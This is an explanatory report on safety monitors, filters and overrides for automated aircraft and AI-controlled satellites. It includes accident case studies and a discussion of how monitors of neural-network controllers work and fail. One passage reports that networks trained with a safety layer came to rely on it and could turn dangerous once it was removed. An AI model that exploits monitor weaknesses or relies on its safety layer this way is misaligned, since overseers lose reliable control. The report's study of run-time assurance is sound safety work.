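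More air forces are adopting automatic recovery. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy is preparing to install it on Super Hornets and Growlers. On December 2, 2026, the Israeli newspaper Maariv reported that Israel had signed a contract to fit its F-16s with a system that takes over even if the pilot is unconscious.

### How F-16 pilots came to trust it

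Automatic ground collision avoidance takes the controls from fighter pilots, and it could easily have failed because they refused to use it. Researchers tracked pilots' opinions of the system for three years after it entered service, and *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises the results.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
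| Had experienced an activation | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |
| Trust in the system | Varied, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high |

In the first year, many pilots knew little about the system, and early errors made them uncertain. Some units flew with it switched off, and some turned it off for formation flights. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) found in interviews that pilots often blamed the hardware for faults. That may have protected the software's reputation while engineers fixed the problems.

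Stories of saves did much to raise pilots' trust, especially the video of the unconscious student. The chevrons made the system easier to predict. Instructors also had pilots practise with the recovery button, so automatic pull-ups felt familiar. By the third year, the system was part of the training curriculum, and the researchers had passed pilots' comments to the engineers improving it.

The surveys can't show whether individual pilots changed their minds, because the number of participants fell by almost half and it is unclear from the summary whether the same people answered each year. Trust also differs from reliability, since a dramatic video can convince pilots that the system works without showing how often it fails.

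The system apparently still made some needless pull-ups. In the third year, 34% of 77 pilots, or about 26, had experienced an activation, while the whole fleet had only ten confirmed saves by mid-2020. Some of the other activations may have prevented crashes that nobody confirmed, and others may have come when a pilot was about to pull up anyway. But pilots in the second year reported growing concern about a new kind of nuisance, and by the third year a fix was on its way. The 1997 tests had produced a good threshold, but planned dives could not reproduce everything that pilots would do in service.

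### Flying closer to the ground

Before the system entered service, Koltai and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots who had flown with it. Three said that having it would change the way they flew, and one said he had flown lower and felt more comfortable doing so. A pilot who relies on the system this way offsets the safety it adds and may be in trouble if it fails.

Test pilots disagreed about the chevrons that warn of an automatic pull-up. Some wanted them because they give the pilot a chance to act first. Others feared that pilots would use them to judge how close to the ground they could fly. Developmental test pilots generally wanted the chevrons off by default, while operational test pilots wanted them on.

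By the third year of the later study, pilots were using the chevrons in training and operations for strafing, which means diving at a ground target and firing the jet's gun. The chevrons could make strafing safer if they prompt pilots to break off sooner, or more dangerous if pilots wait for them before breaking off. Lyons doesn't report which happened. Koltai and colleagues had proposed a simulator experiment to compare how low pilots fly with and without the chevrons, and data recorded on real flights could help answer the same question.

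### What changes when an AI is flying

The method of setting the threshold carries over well to AI. Engineers can measure when competent pilots would act, choose a recovery that uses most of the vehicle's ability, and treat needless interventions as failures from the start. An AI won't resent losing control or switch the safety layer off, but its operators might if the layer keeps interrupting missions. Operators need to see why it acted and experience it in training, much as the F-16 pilots did. Trust in an AI aircraft also changes with experience. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 200 hours of test flights and describes how changes in trust altered people's behaviour.

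The 1.5-second threshold may not carry over to an AI. It reflects how late human pilots are willing to pull up, and an AI has no comfort limit. If nobody is on board, engineers could let the layer act earlier to leave more room for map errors. But if the AI's job includes flying very low, an earlier threshold would interrupt it constantly.

A more serious difference is that an AI may be less independent of the safety monitor than a human pilot is. Auto GCAS has a good record partly because the pilot and the software usually fail for unrelated reasons. For example, a pilot's inner ear can give a false sense of level flight without affecting the jet's satellite receiver or terrain map. An AI may share both with the monitor, which makes it more likely that one fault will cause both the AI and the monitor to fail.

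Returning control to an AI is also riskier than returning it to a pilot. A pilot who blacked out usually wakes up, and one who was disoriented may realise it during the pull-up. An AI function that dived because of a software fault may still have the fault afterwards, so its safety layer would need the kind of latched recovery described earlier. The override also needs to change, because the AI should not be able to overrule the system that restrains it.

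Finally, an AI might need rescuing much more often than human pilots do. The system completed 1,670 test pull-ups without a failure, so engineers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 560 attempts under similar conditions. If it failed once in 560 attempts, a fleet of 600 jets with human pilots, which needs about 1.6 rescues a year, would lose about one jet every 350 years. If an AI instead flew each jet towards the ground once a month, the same fleet would need 7,200 rescues a year and could lose about 13 jets annually.

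## Monitors and safety filters for AI on satellites

A safe fallback for a satellite is a state in which it can survive until people on the ground have worked out what went wrong, which may take days. A drone's safety layer can land it, and automatic ground collision avoidance can return a jet to its pilot, but a satellite can't stop or land, and nobody is on board to take over.

### Fault protection and safe mode

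Most satellites use safe mode as this fallback. It keeps the satellite powered, at a safe temperature and able to communicate, often by turning the solar panels towards the Sun and switching off everything that isn't essential. InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram German satellite, can simply stop controlling its orientation instead of turning towards the Sun. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) explain in *LeLaR* that it has solar panels on each long side, so it collects more energy than it uses even while tumbling. A satellite with panels on only one side could run out of power if it did the same.

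Safe mode is usually the last step in *fault protection*, the automatic responses that keep a spacecraft alive without help from the ground. *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set on a 6U CubeSat, a standard type of satellite measuring about 30 by 20 by 10 centimetres. A timer resets the flight computer unless the lowest-priority task restarts the timer at least every ten seconds. If any other program takes over the processor, that task can't run and the computer resets. If a software update fails, the computer goes back to an original copy of the software that never changes during the flight. If the battery voltage or a temperature crosses a threshold, the satellite may enter safe mode, which turns off the experimental equipment and suspends the schedule.

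These responses protect against an AI function's mistakes because they react to symptoms, such as a low battery, whatever the cause. But they may react late. This CubeSat spends about 28 minutes of each 94-minute orbit in the Earth's shadow. A similar satellite that uses 10 watts normally and 3 watts in safe mode would need 4.7 watt-hours to keep working through the shadow, but only 1.4 in safe mode. If an AI function had kept the solar panels turned away from the Sun, fault protection could still save the satellite by entering safe mode with a little over 1.4 watt-hours left. A monitor that predicted the shortage could have turned the panels back while the satellite was still in sunlight, allowing it to keep working.

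### When safe mode could cause a collision

Safe mode can be the wrong response when a spacecraft is close to another one. Suppose a repair spacecraft is 100 metres from a satellite, approaching at 10 centimetres per second, and due to brake in ten minutes. After five minutes, a fault puts it into safe mode. The computer cancels the braking burn and turns the spacecraft towards the Sun, perhaps losing sight of the satellite. Ignoring orbital motion, the two collide less than 12 minutes later.

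Orbital motion makes it hard for a spacecraft even to wait near another one. A spacecraft in a circular orbit 100 metres below another gains about 940 metres on it with every orbit, so it can't hold its relative position without firing its thrusters. In 2005 NASA's DART spacecraft, which was designed to approach another satellite on its own, hit that satellite after a series of faults.

Mission planners can make safe mode acceptable again by choosing a path with *passive safety*, which *Verifying safety of an autonomous spacecraft rendezvous mission* (2017) defines as keeping a safe distance from the other spacecraft even after losing power and communication. *Successive Convexification for Passively-Safe Spacecraft Rendezvous on Near Rectilinear Halo Orbit* (2025) describes the approach to Gateway, a space station designed for lunar orbit. Until a visiting spacecraft has permission to enter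 a 10-kilometre sphere around the station, its path must keep it outside that sphere for 24 hours if it stops using its engines. Once it has permission, its path must keep it outside a smaller sphere for the same period. This gives controllers a day to regain control.

To dock, a spacecraft must eventually follow a path that meets its target, and drifting is then no longer safe. The recovery function must instead be an *active abort*, a burn that takes the spacecraft away. *Fast, Safe, and Propellant-Efficient Spacecraft Planning under Clohessy-Wiltshire-Hill Dynamics* (2016) requires such an escape to exist at every point on the path, even if some thrusters no longer fire. This allows more efficient approaches than passive safety does, but it does not protect a spacecraft that loses all control. *Passively Safe Convex Guidance for Cislunar Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026) combines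 the two methods. The spacecraft normally follows a passively safe path and can calculate an active abort if it leaves that path.

A safety monitor for an AI function that flies a spacecraft near others needs at least two recovery functions. It can respond to a fault by putting the spacecraft into safe mode when the others are far away, but when they are close, it must first move the spacecraft to a safe path.

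### The limits that apply in orbit

An AI function in orbit may have to stay within many limits at once. The AFRL programme described in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* enforced 14 limits in simulations of satellites working close together. The table gives typical examples. The 45-degree and 20-degree limits come from real satellites.

| Limit | Example | What could happen otherwise |
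|---|---|---|
| Sun angle | Keep a sensor at least 45° from the Sun | Sunlight blinds or damages the sensor |
| Power | Keep enough charge to get through the Earth's shadow | The computer and radio shut down |
| Heat | Don't leave one side facing the Sun for too long | Batteries or electronics overheat |
| Fuel | Keep a reserve for avoiding collisions | The satellite can no longer dodge |
| Rotation rate | Turn no faster than 20° per second | The turn strains flexible antennas and weakens the radio link |
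| Keep-out zone | Stay outside a sphere around another spacecraft | The two collide |

Some of these limits conflict. A satellite may have to spend its fuel reserve to stay out of a keep-out zone, or turn its panels away from the Sun to protect a sensor. Engineers therefore separate hard limits, which the satellite must never break, from soft ones, which it may break if it has no alternative.

The AFRL team used a safety filter to enforce most of the 14 limits together. The team could not write the limits on fuel use in the mathematical form the filter requires, so a separate switching system enforced those.

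The team also studied neural networks trained with a safety layer in place. The layer can guide a network towards safe behaviour, but unless the training penalised the network whenever the layer intervened, the network came to rely on the layer to handle risky situations. Such a network could perform very well in tests and become dangerous once somebody switched the layer off.

### What a filter can reach

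A satellite's control software usually has several layers. One chooses the task, another picks a direction to point in, and a third drives the *reaction wheels*, which turn the satellite one way by spinning the other way. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, point out that different companies may supply these layers. Engineers building a safety filter may therefore have access to only one layer, and this determines which limits they can enforce.

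| Where the filter acts | What it can change | What it can enforce well | What it can't control directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Which images to take, and when | Battery charge over the next few orbits | The path of each turn |
| Direction | Where the satellite should point | The Sun angle at the end of a turn | Rotation rate and wheel torque |
| Wheels or thrusters | Each torque or burn | Rotation rate, and the Sun angle throughout a turn | Whether the task was sensible |

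Suppose a filter can change only the requested direction. The satellite's sensor points 50 degrees to one side of the Sun, and the AI function requests a direction 50 degrees to the other side. Both directions meet the 45-degree limit, but the shortest turn between them sweeps the sensor across the Sun. At one degree per second, the sensor would spend 90 seconds inside the forbidden zone.

The filter could send the satellite by way of a third direction, at right angles to the Sun and to the other two directions. This would keep the sensor at least 50 degrees from the Sun but lengthen the turn from 100 degrees to 180. The filter's designers would also have to know that the layer below takes the shortest route between directions. Otherwise, they would have to forbid many safe turns. Hobbs and colleagues therefore describe filters at this level as conservative and limited in what they can enforce.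 A filter that controls the wheels can check the sensor's angle throughout the turn and make smaller corrections.

### Predicting bad performance before a limit is near

A safety filter blocks a command that would break a limit. It doesn't stop an AI function from performing badly within its limits, for example by pointing a camera at empty ocean all day. A *watchdog* predicts when the AI function is about to perform badly. Engineers also call the reset timer on a flight computer a watchdog, but that timer detects only that software has stopped running, not that it is making bad decisions.

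The watchdog that Hobbs and colleagues tested, BetterNet, monitors the activity inside the neural network. Before the flight, the team ran the network through many simulations, recorded this activity and how well the network performed, and fitted a statistical model that links the two. During the flight, the model estimates the chance that the network will meet its requirements. It also calculates an outlier score, which rises when the situation is unlike those in the simulations.

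A watchdog of this kind is less independent than a safety filter with its own sensors and definition of danger, because it takes its information from the network it is checking. Engineers would probably have to refit it whenever they retrained the network. Like any statistical prediction, it can also raise false alarms or miss real problems. Engineers should therefore use it only alongside a safety filter.

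Its main advantage is that it gives the satellite time to respond. If the watchdog warns early enough, the satellite can switch to a simpler controller that can still finish the task. Hobbs and colleagues call this a *reversionary* response. Unlike safe mode, it doesn't stop the mission.

### A neural network that had to avoid the Sun

Hobbs and colleagues tested a neural network that chose pointing directions for a 6U CubeSat in low Earth orbit. They trained it with *reinforcement learning*, in which a network tries actions in a simulation and receives rewards for good results. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. The satellite's ordinary control system carried out the turns.

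Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten processor tests and eight hardware tests. In a processor test, the network runs on the same kind of computer it uses in flight, connected to a simulated satellite that responds to its decisions. A hardware test adds a copy of the satellite's attitude control board.

The processor tests exposed two problems. The network was sending new directions too often for the satellite to settle between turns, and the software that calculated the commands contained an error. Neither problem was in the network's choice of where to point, and a test that only checked whether the software ran could easily have missed the first one. The team had not yet used the hardware tests to simulate broken sensors or wheels, so these tests provide little evidence about how the network would perform after a fault.

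The flight closely matched the ground tests. The satellite's orientation was typically within five degrees of the predicted one, with the largest differences just after big turns. But the team made this comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting position and motion, which nobody could have known precisely in advance. The close match is good evidence that the simulator was accurate, but not that engineers could have forecast this flight.

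In orbit, the Sun's direction gradually moved towards the target. The network turned the sensor away and kept it outside the 45-degree zone, but at about 1,250 seconds the sensor was more than 30 degrees from its target. This was not necessarily a mistake. A sensor within 30 degrees of the target can be at most 30 degrees farther from the Sun than the target is, so both requirements can be met only if:

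angle between target and Sun ≥ 45° − 30° = 15°.

When the Sun was closer to the target than that, no controller could have met both requirements, and the network correctly prioritized Sun avoidance. A better controller could have met both if the Sun was farther away.

The performance predicted by the watchdog began to fall at about 900 seconds, almost six minutes before the satellite lost its target. That is promising, because it would have left enough time to warn an operator or switch controllers. But this was one event in one flight, so it gives little evidence of how often the watchdog would miss a problem or raise a false alarm. The outlier score stayed low throughout, so the flight also didn't test whether the watchdog can detect an unfamiliar situation. Because the Sun's path is predictable, a simple geometric calculation could have predicted the conflict at least an orbit ahead. A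 watchdog would be more valuable for problems that can't be predicted this way, such as a slowly failing sensor.

Hobbs and colleagues left the safety filter's performance to a later paper, which does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. The published results cover how the network behaved and what the watchdog predicted, but not whether the filter would have intervened at the right times.

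### Which reports describe the same flight

AFRL (2026) announced in July that a neural network had controlled a CubeSat's orientation within a single orbit, without human intervention. Infobae's *Cómo funciona la IA que controla satélites sin intervención de humanos* (2026) notes that the flight also tested a watchdog and a run-time assurance system, but only in shadow mode, so neither took control.

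This is very probably the flight that Hobbs and colleagues analysed, although neither account identifies the other. Both involve a CubeSat, a network trained by reinforcement learning, and the same two safety layers. The paper also has an author at AFRL and describes the flight as building on AFRL's research. If it was the same flight, the network held the satellite away from the Sun without a filter, and the main protection against a mistake was presumably the satellite's ordinary fault protection.

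The satellite may also be the one that Lupu and colleagues describe. Both are 6U CubeSats with similar onboard software, and the two papers share several authors from the Aerospace Corporation, a US research organisation. But this link is weaker, because Lupu and colleagues mention another team's experiment on their satellite, but not this one.

Press reports have made AFRL's flight sound more significant than it was. Space Connect describes the network as controlling the satellite's "bus", the platform that also manages power, communications and heat, but AFRL reports only that it controlled orientation. Infobae calls the flight the first time an AI had directly controlled an essential function of a spacecraft, but a network on the InnoCube satellite had controlled its orientation nine months before AFRL's announcement. An AI that used explicit rules and models rather than a neural network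 had also run NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, launched in 1998, for a combined 24 hours.

If the match between AFRL's announcement and the Hobbs paper is right, the reports cover four series of tests.

| Test | What the AI controlled | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| InnoCube, University of Würzburg, from October 2025 | The torque of three reaction wheels | Limits on each command, a monitor that switched the network off, and a 15-minute time limit |
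| Moon tracking on a CubeSat, November 2025 to January 2026 | Pointing, based on where a network located the Moon in images | A time limit, a reset timer and safe mode |
| AFRL's CubeSat, announced July 2026 | The direction in which to point | Presumably ordinary fault protection, as the watchdog and filter only recorded |
| Shield AI and Sedaro, announced August 2026 | Imaging tasks, pointing and battery use | Software that had to approve each command |

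### A monitor that could switch the network off

InnoCube has the best-documented safety layer of the four. On October 30, 2025, its neural network turned the satellite to a commanded orientation, and the satellite settled to within one degree on every axis after 114 seconds. An independent monitor, the Safety Cage, ran alongside the network. The software reduced any command that exceeded the limits on wheel torque and speed. If the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis, the monitor switched the network off. The satellite would then idle until an operator reset it, which was enough because InnoCube is safe while tumbling.

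The team had trained the first version of the network without a limit on rotation rate, so it could have tripped the monitor on a large turn. They retrained it with a penalty for exceeding ten degrees per second, which left a margin below the monitor's limit.

The limits on wheel speed also restrict how fast the satellite can turn, because any spin the wheel gains is balanced by the satellite turning the other way:

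satellite's rotation rate = wheel speed × wheel's inertia ÷ satellite's inertia.

With the inertias that Djebko and colleagues give, a wheel at its limit of 1,500 revolutions per minute could make a motionless InnoCube turn at about 12 degrees per second around either of its two wide axes. The satellite turns more easily around its long axis, where even the lower limit of 700 revolutions per minute allows about 24 degrees per second. The wheel limits are therefore enough for the two wide axes, but the long axis also needs the direct check on rotation rate.

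That check and the network both rely on the same gyroscopes to measure the satellite's rotation. If a gyroscope wrongly showed that the satellite was still, the network might keep spinning it faster while the monitor detected nothing wrong. The wheel limits would still help against this common-cause failure because they depend on wheel-speed readings rather than the gyroscopes. However, one of those readings once jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute although the satellite's motion didn't change. Close to the limit, a false jump like that could cause a needless intervention.

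### Ordinary errors around a learned function

In the Moon-tracking tests, the neural network's only task was to locate the Moon in thermal images. Conventional software then calculated how far to turn the satellite. In early runs, the satellite kept swinging past the Moon, partly because someone had accidentally set each correction to twice the measured error. If the Moon was 10 pixels to the left, the software aimed 20 pixels to the left, which left the Moon 10 pixels to the right. Delayed images made the overshoot worse.

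On January 9, 2026, the software ended up aiming at a point more than 2,300 pixels from the centre of an image about 640 pixels wide. Lupu and colleagues list safeguards that would have acted on a low battery or a frozen computer, but none that checked the pointing commands. A monitor could have caught this error with a simple rule that if the software detects the Moon in an image, the position it calculates for the Moon must be inside that image.

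The team reduced the correction in two steps, from twice the pointing error to half of it, and used more recent images. On January 30, the satellite pointed to within about one pixel of the Moon after three minutes. The earlier swings were harmless because the satellite has no engine and can communicate in almost any orientation. The same mistake could have been serious on a telescope that must not point too close to the Sun.

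### Simulating a command before approving it

An AI had the broadest job in the test by Shield AI and Sedaro, a simulation company. Shield AI (2026) reports that its Hivemind software planned the work of six satellites, one real and five virtual, balancing imaging tasks against battery charge, pointing and spacecraft health. Over 24 hours, the real satellite carried out 189 of Hivemind's commands, and Sedaro's SAFE software approved all of them.

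SAFE runs a simulation on board the satellite to predict what a decision would do, much like a monitor that uses forward prediction. In an earlier test, Sedaro ran 150 such simulations on a satellite at more than 200 times real-time speed. At that rate, the software can simulate the next hour in less than 18 seconds. This is fast enough for slow dangers such as a draining battery, but it would be too slow for a wheel spinning out of control. The prediction's accuracy also depends on how closely the simulation matches the real satellite. If a real solar panel has degraded and the simulated one hasn't, SAFE could approve a plan that drains the battery.

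Shield AI doesn't report how many commands SAFE rejected. If it rejected none, the test showed that Hivemind and SAFE could work together for a day, but not that SAFE would stop a bad command. In a second experiment, SAFE and Sedaro's simulators planned the satellite's activities themselves and raised the success rate of attempts to start radio contact by eight percentage points. Shield AI doesn't mention any separate system that checked their decisions.

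## When the protective system is wrong, and who can overrule it

A system that can take control to prevent an accident can also cause one. Protective or corrective functions acting on false information crashed two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, threw passengers against the ceiling of an Airbus and broke up a Japanese satellite. In the collision over Überlingen, the protective system was right, but one crew followed a controller's instruction to do the opposite.

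None of these systems used machine learning, but they are relevant to AI because the constraint layer around an AI function is meant to be the same kind of software, which reads sensors, detects a danger and takes over. Its sensors can fail, its designers can misjudge how people will react, and its recovery function can contain a mistake that stays hidden until the vehicle needs that function.

### One sensor and repeated commands on the 737 MAX

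The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could push down the nose of a 737 MAX without a command from the pilots. Boeing added it to make the aircraft handle acceptably at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle is too large, the wing stalls. MCAS lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser on the tail, and it operated only while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up.

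Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on October 29, 2018 with a misaligned angle-of-attack sensor, as Bellamy (2019) reports from the Indonesian investigation. MCAS relied on that one sensor. Because the sensor's reading stayed wrong, MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board (Molloy, *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019). According to AirInsight, the pilots' manuals did not cover MCAS.

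Boeing could rely on one sensor partly because it assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that this assumption followed FAA guidance, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. Boeing had rated a mistaken MCAS command as a "major" failure, two steps below catastrophic, which did not require a more rigorous analysis. The FAA's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe has little effect if the failure has already been rated as less than catastrophic.

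The analysis also left out repeated mistaken commands. During development, Boeing had raised the limit on each MCAS stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, according to *MAX's Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures*. If the pilots did not correct them, two commands at the new limit would move the stabiliser five degrees, more than eight times the original limit for one command.

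A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes a six-minute flight in which MCAS issued four commands, again because of one invalid sensor. The crew found the commands increasingly hard, and eventually impossible, to oppose.

The Indonesian investigators concluded that MCAS should have had a fail-safe design and redundancy. According to AirlineRatings, Boeing changed it to use both angle-of-attack sensors, act only once in response to wrong data, and stay within a maximum limit. Comparing two sensors can't show which one is wrong, but if they disagree, MCAS can stay inactive and leave the flying to the pilots. The case also supports a broader rule that engineers should limit the total effect of a safety layer's repeated interventions as well as the size of each one.

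### Three sensors and a gap of 1.2 seconds on Qantas 72

Redundant sensors did not prevent an accident on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth on October 7, 2008. The aircraft had three units that measured speed, altitude and angle of attack. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, one of them began to send false spikes at 37,000 feet. Two minutes later, the flight control computers reacted to spikes in the angle-of-attack data and pitched the aircraft down, injuring at least 110 of the 303 passengers.

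The computers were providing *flight-envelope protection*, which keeps an aircraft within a safe range of speeds, angles and loads. Lowering the nose is the right response to an approaching stall, but this aircraft was not close to stalling. The ATSB found the other two units were working correctly.

When the software detected a spike, it ignored the new data and used an earlier good value for 1.2 seconds, but another spike could get through if it arrived just as that period ended. flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72* quotes the bureau's finding that the software was generally very effective but couldn't manage spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008* adds that the faulty unit did not mark its data as invalid, and that the safety assessment in the early 1990s had not fully considered frequent spikes.

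This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, according to Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive*. That rate is below the limit for a hazardous failure, which is one in ten million flight hours. A reasonably designed system with a good record can therefore still have a flaw that only one pattern of errors exposes. Investigators never found out what triggered the spikes.

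Airbus redesigned the software so that wrong data from any one unit can't affect it (ATSB, 2011). As a design rule, engineers must count the redundant sensors and also test how the system compares them, including with intermittent errors. The FAA's *Special Conditions* for the later Airbus A350 also requires that failure of a protection "must not create hazardous flight conditions".

### A false rotation and a wrong sign on Hitomi

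Japan's Hitomi X-ray satellite broke up on March 26, 2016, less than six weeks after launch. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), from the Japanese space agency JAXA, explains how the satellite's control software created a problem and its safe mode made that problem severe enough to destroy it.

Hitomi used gyroscopes to measure how fast it was turning and a star tracker to correct their drift. After each large turn, the software restarted its estimate of that drift. Engineers had chosen settings that let the estimate swing widely but briefly, so that observations could begin sooner. Normally the star tracker quickly corrected the estimate, but on March 26 the tracker lost its lock on the stars just after the restart, and the estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees per hour.

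Hitomi was still, but its software calculated that it was turning at 21.7 degrees per hour. The software used the reaction wheels to cancel this nonexistent rotation, which set the satellite turning for real. The star tracker recovered after about four minutes, but at that rate a one-degree error takes less than three minutes to build up. The two estimates of Hitomi's orientation now differed by more than one degree, so the software rejected the star tracker's correct data under a rule meant to exclude occasional bad readings.

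| Time in Japan | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 04:10 | The false rotation rate becomes fixed |
| About 04:14 | The star tracker recovers, but the software rejects its data |
| 05:49, 07:31 and 09:52 | Ground stations receive abnormal readings |
| 10:06 to 10:10 | Hitomi enters a safe mode that uses its thrusters |
| About 10:37 | The satellite breaks up |

A sun sensor could have revealed the error, but the engineers had left it out of the decision to enter safe mode. The sensor was accurate only within 20 degrees, and Hitomi could point up to 30 degrees from the Sun in normal use, so relying on it might have interrupted observations needlessly. The software instead used its own estimate of the Sun's direction, which contained the same error. The designers of Auto GCAS also gave priority to avoiding needless interventions, but they did it by making the system act late rather than by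 giving up an independent measurement.

JAXA suggests that a sun sensor with a wider view could have triggered safe mode once Hitomi had turned 30 degrees away from the Sun. If its panels had been facing the Sun at the start, Hitomi would have reached that angle in under an hour and a half. That safe mode would have used the wheels and a backup computer, and would have reset the false estimate before the thrusters had to fire.

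Instead, the wheels kept absorbing momentum until they reached their limit, and Hitomi switched to its thrusters. The thruster settings had been wrong since February 28. A contractor had recalculated them three days earlier, because the satellite was about to extend a long structure that would change its balance. The operator didn't know to make certain negative numbers positive before entering them in a second program, which had no manual.

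JAXA gives a simplified example of the effect. Suppose the software needs a turn in the negative direction, which requires thrusters 2 and 4.

| Firing times, in arbitrary units | Thruster 1 | Thruster 2 | Thruster 3 | Thruster 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct settings | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Wrong signs | 0 | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| After subtracting the lowest value from each | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

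The subtraction normally saves fuel by removing thruster firings that cancel each other out. Here it turned the impossible negative times into a valid command for the opposite direction, so each attempt to stop the rotation could speed it up. JAXA estimates that the solar panels would break off at about 150 degrees per second, or 25 turns a minute.

A simulation would probably have shown that the settings were wrong. The contractor's staff had a simulator, but one operator asked another to run it without explaining that the new settings needed checking. JAXA then ordered the upload without confirming that anyone had checked them. The settings stayed on board for 27 days because nothing used them.

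JAXA adopted three technical rules. Software must not reject a star tracker's data for long periods. If those data are unavailable, the software must determine the satellite's orientation from independent measurements, such as sun-sensor readings or the power from the solar panels. Operators must use control settings they verified before launch, or test new ones in a simulator before sending them. JAXA also separated the jobs of project manager and lead scientist and made independent verification of software mandatory.

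### Two opposite instructions over Überlingen

On July 1, 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency.

The two aircraft were at 36,000 feet, and a single controller was working that night. His main telephone line and the system that should have warned him of a conflict were both out of order. According to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), he should have acted at least 90 seconds before the crash but acted only 44 seconds before, when he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. At that altitude TCAS issues its instruction about 35 seconds ahead, so its instruction to climb came almost immediately after his.

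Both TCAS units had coordinated correctly, and the Boeing's crew descended as instructed. According to the BFU's cockpit timeline, one pilot in the Tupolev pointed out that TCAS "says climb", and another replied that the controller was "guiding us down". The Tupolev's crew kept descending. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS commanded a faster climb. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, after each had descended more than 1,100 feet.

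International rules did not make clear which instruction the crew should follow, and Aviation Safety Network quotes the investigators' finding that the rules and manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory. US rules already gave priority to TCAS, according to Albright (2012). Albright also describes a similar conflict 17 months earlier, when a controller in Japan gave one of two airliners an instruction that contradicted TCAS. The two planes, carrying 677 people in total, missed each other by 35 feet.

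The investigators decided that the only sensible procedure was for the crew to follow the TCAS instruction immediately and then tell the controller. *Investigation Report May 2004* explains that checking with the controller first could use up the time needed to avoid a collision. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) later made this priority explicit. Engineers also improved TCAS's ability to reverse its advice if one crew does the opposite.

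A clear rule reduces such conflicts but can't eliminate them. In June 2011, an airliner's crew near Bern followed TCAS at first, then switched to the controller's instruction. Swiss investigators found that the aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of another, according to a copy of their findings that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum.

### What people would have needed to intervene

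An override would have needed something different in each case.

| Case | Time available | What people lacked |
|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Minutes | Knowledge of MCAS, and later the strength to oppose it |
| Qantas 72 | Less than 2 seconds for the first dive | Time |
| Hitomi | More than 4 hours after the first abnormal readings | Clear instructions to act on those readings |
| Überlingen | 44 seconds | An agreed rule about whom to obey |

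FlightGlobal reports that Qantas 72's computers commanded the first dive for less than two seconds. Even on the optimistic assumption that pilots react in three seconds, they could not have used a switch to disable the protection in time. A switch might have helped before the second, milder dive nearly three minutes later, but only if the pilots had worked out which function to disable.

Hitomi's controllers had much more time. The software transmitted a count of how often it had failed to use star-tracker data, and the designers expected people on the ground to watch that count. JAXA found that nobody had communicated this task clearly enough. The controllers' power to overrule the software therefore gave little protection, because they hadn't been clearly told when to use it.

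### Limits a pilot can and can't exceed

Aircraft designers have argued for decades about whether pilots should be able to override a protection. A *hard limit* stops the aircraft from exceeding a certain load or angle however far the pilot moves the controls. A *soft limit* resists, but the pilot can override it with extra force. Airbus generally uses hard limits on its electronically controlled airliners, while Boeing has favoured soft ones.

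In a traditional aircraft, a pilot can often pull harder than the official structural limit allows, because designers leave a reserve of strength. In its conditions for the A350, FAA (2014) acknowledges that some pilots count on this in emergencies, such as when they need to avoid a collision.

Hard limits have an advantage in the same emergencies. In its conditions for a Bombardier jet, FAA (2014) suggests that pilots may feel freer to pull the stick all the way back if they know the system will protect the structure. The agency sees no safety reason to prohibit such limits, but it doesn't require them.

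A simplified calculation shows how close the choice can be. Suppose an airliner in level flight must climb over an obstacle five seconds ahead. Its structural limit is 2.5 g, and the pilot of an aircraft with a soft limit is willing to pull 3 g. Ignoring the time the load takes to build up:

height gained ≈ ½ × (load factor − 1) × g × time².

| | Time spent pulling up | Height gained |
|---|---|---|
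| Hard limit, 2.5 g, no hesitation | 5 s | 184 m |
| Soft limit, 3 g, no hesitation | 5 s | 245 m |
| Soft limit, 3 g, one second's hesitation | 4 s | 157 m |

The soft limit offers 61 metres more, but a pilot who fears damaging the aircraft and hesitates for more than about two-thirds of a second does worse than one who trusts a hard limit. The soft limit is better here if pilots rarely hesitate, and only tests with pilots could show how often they do.

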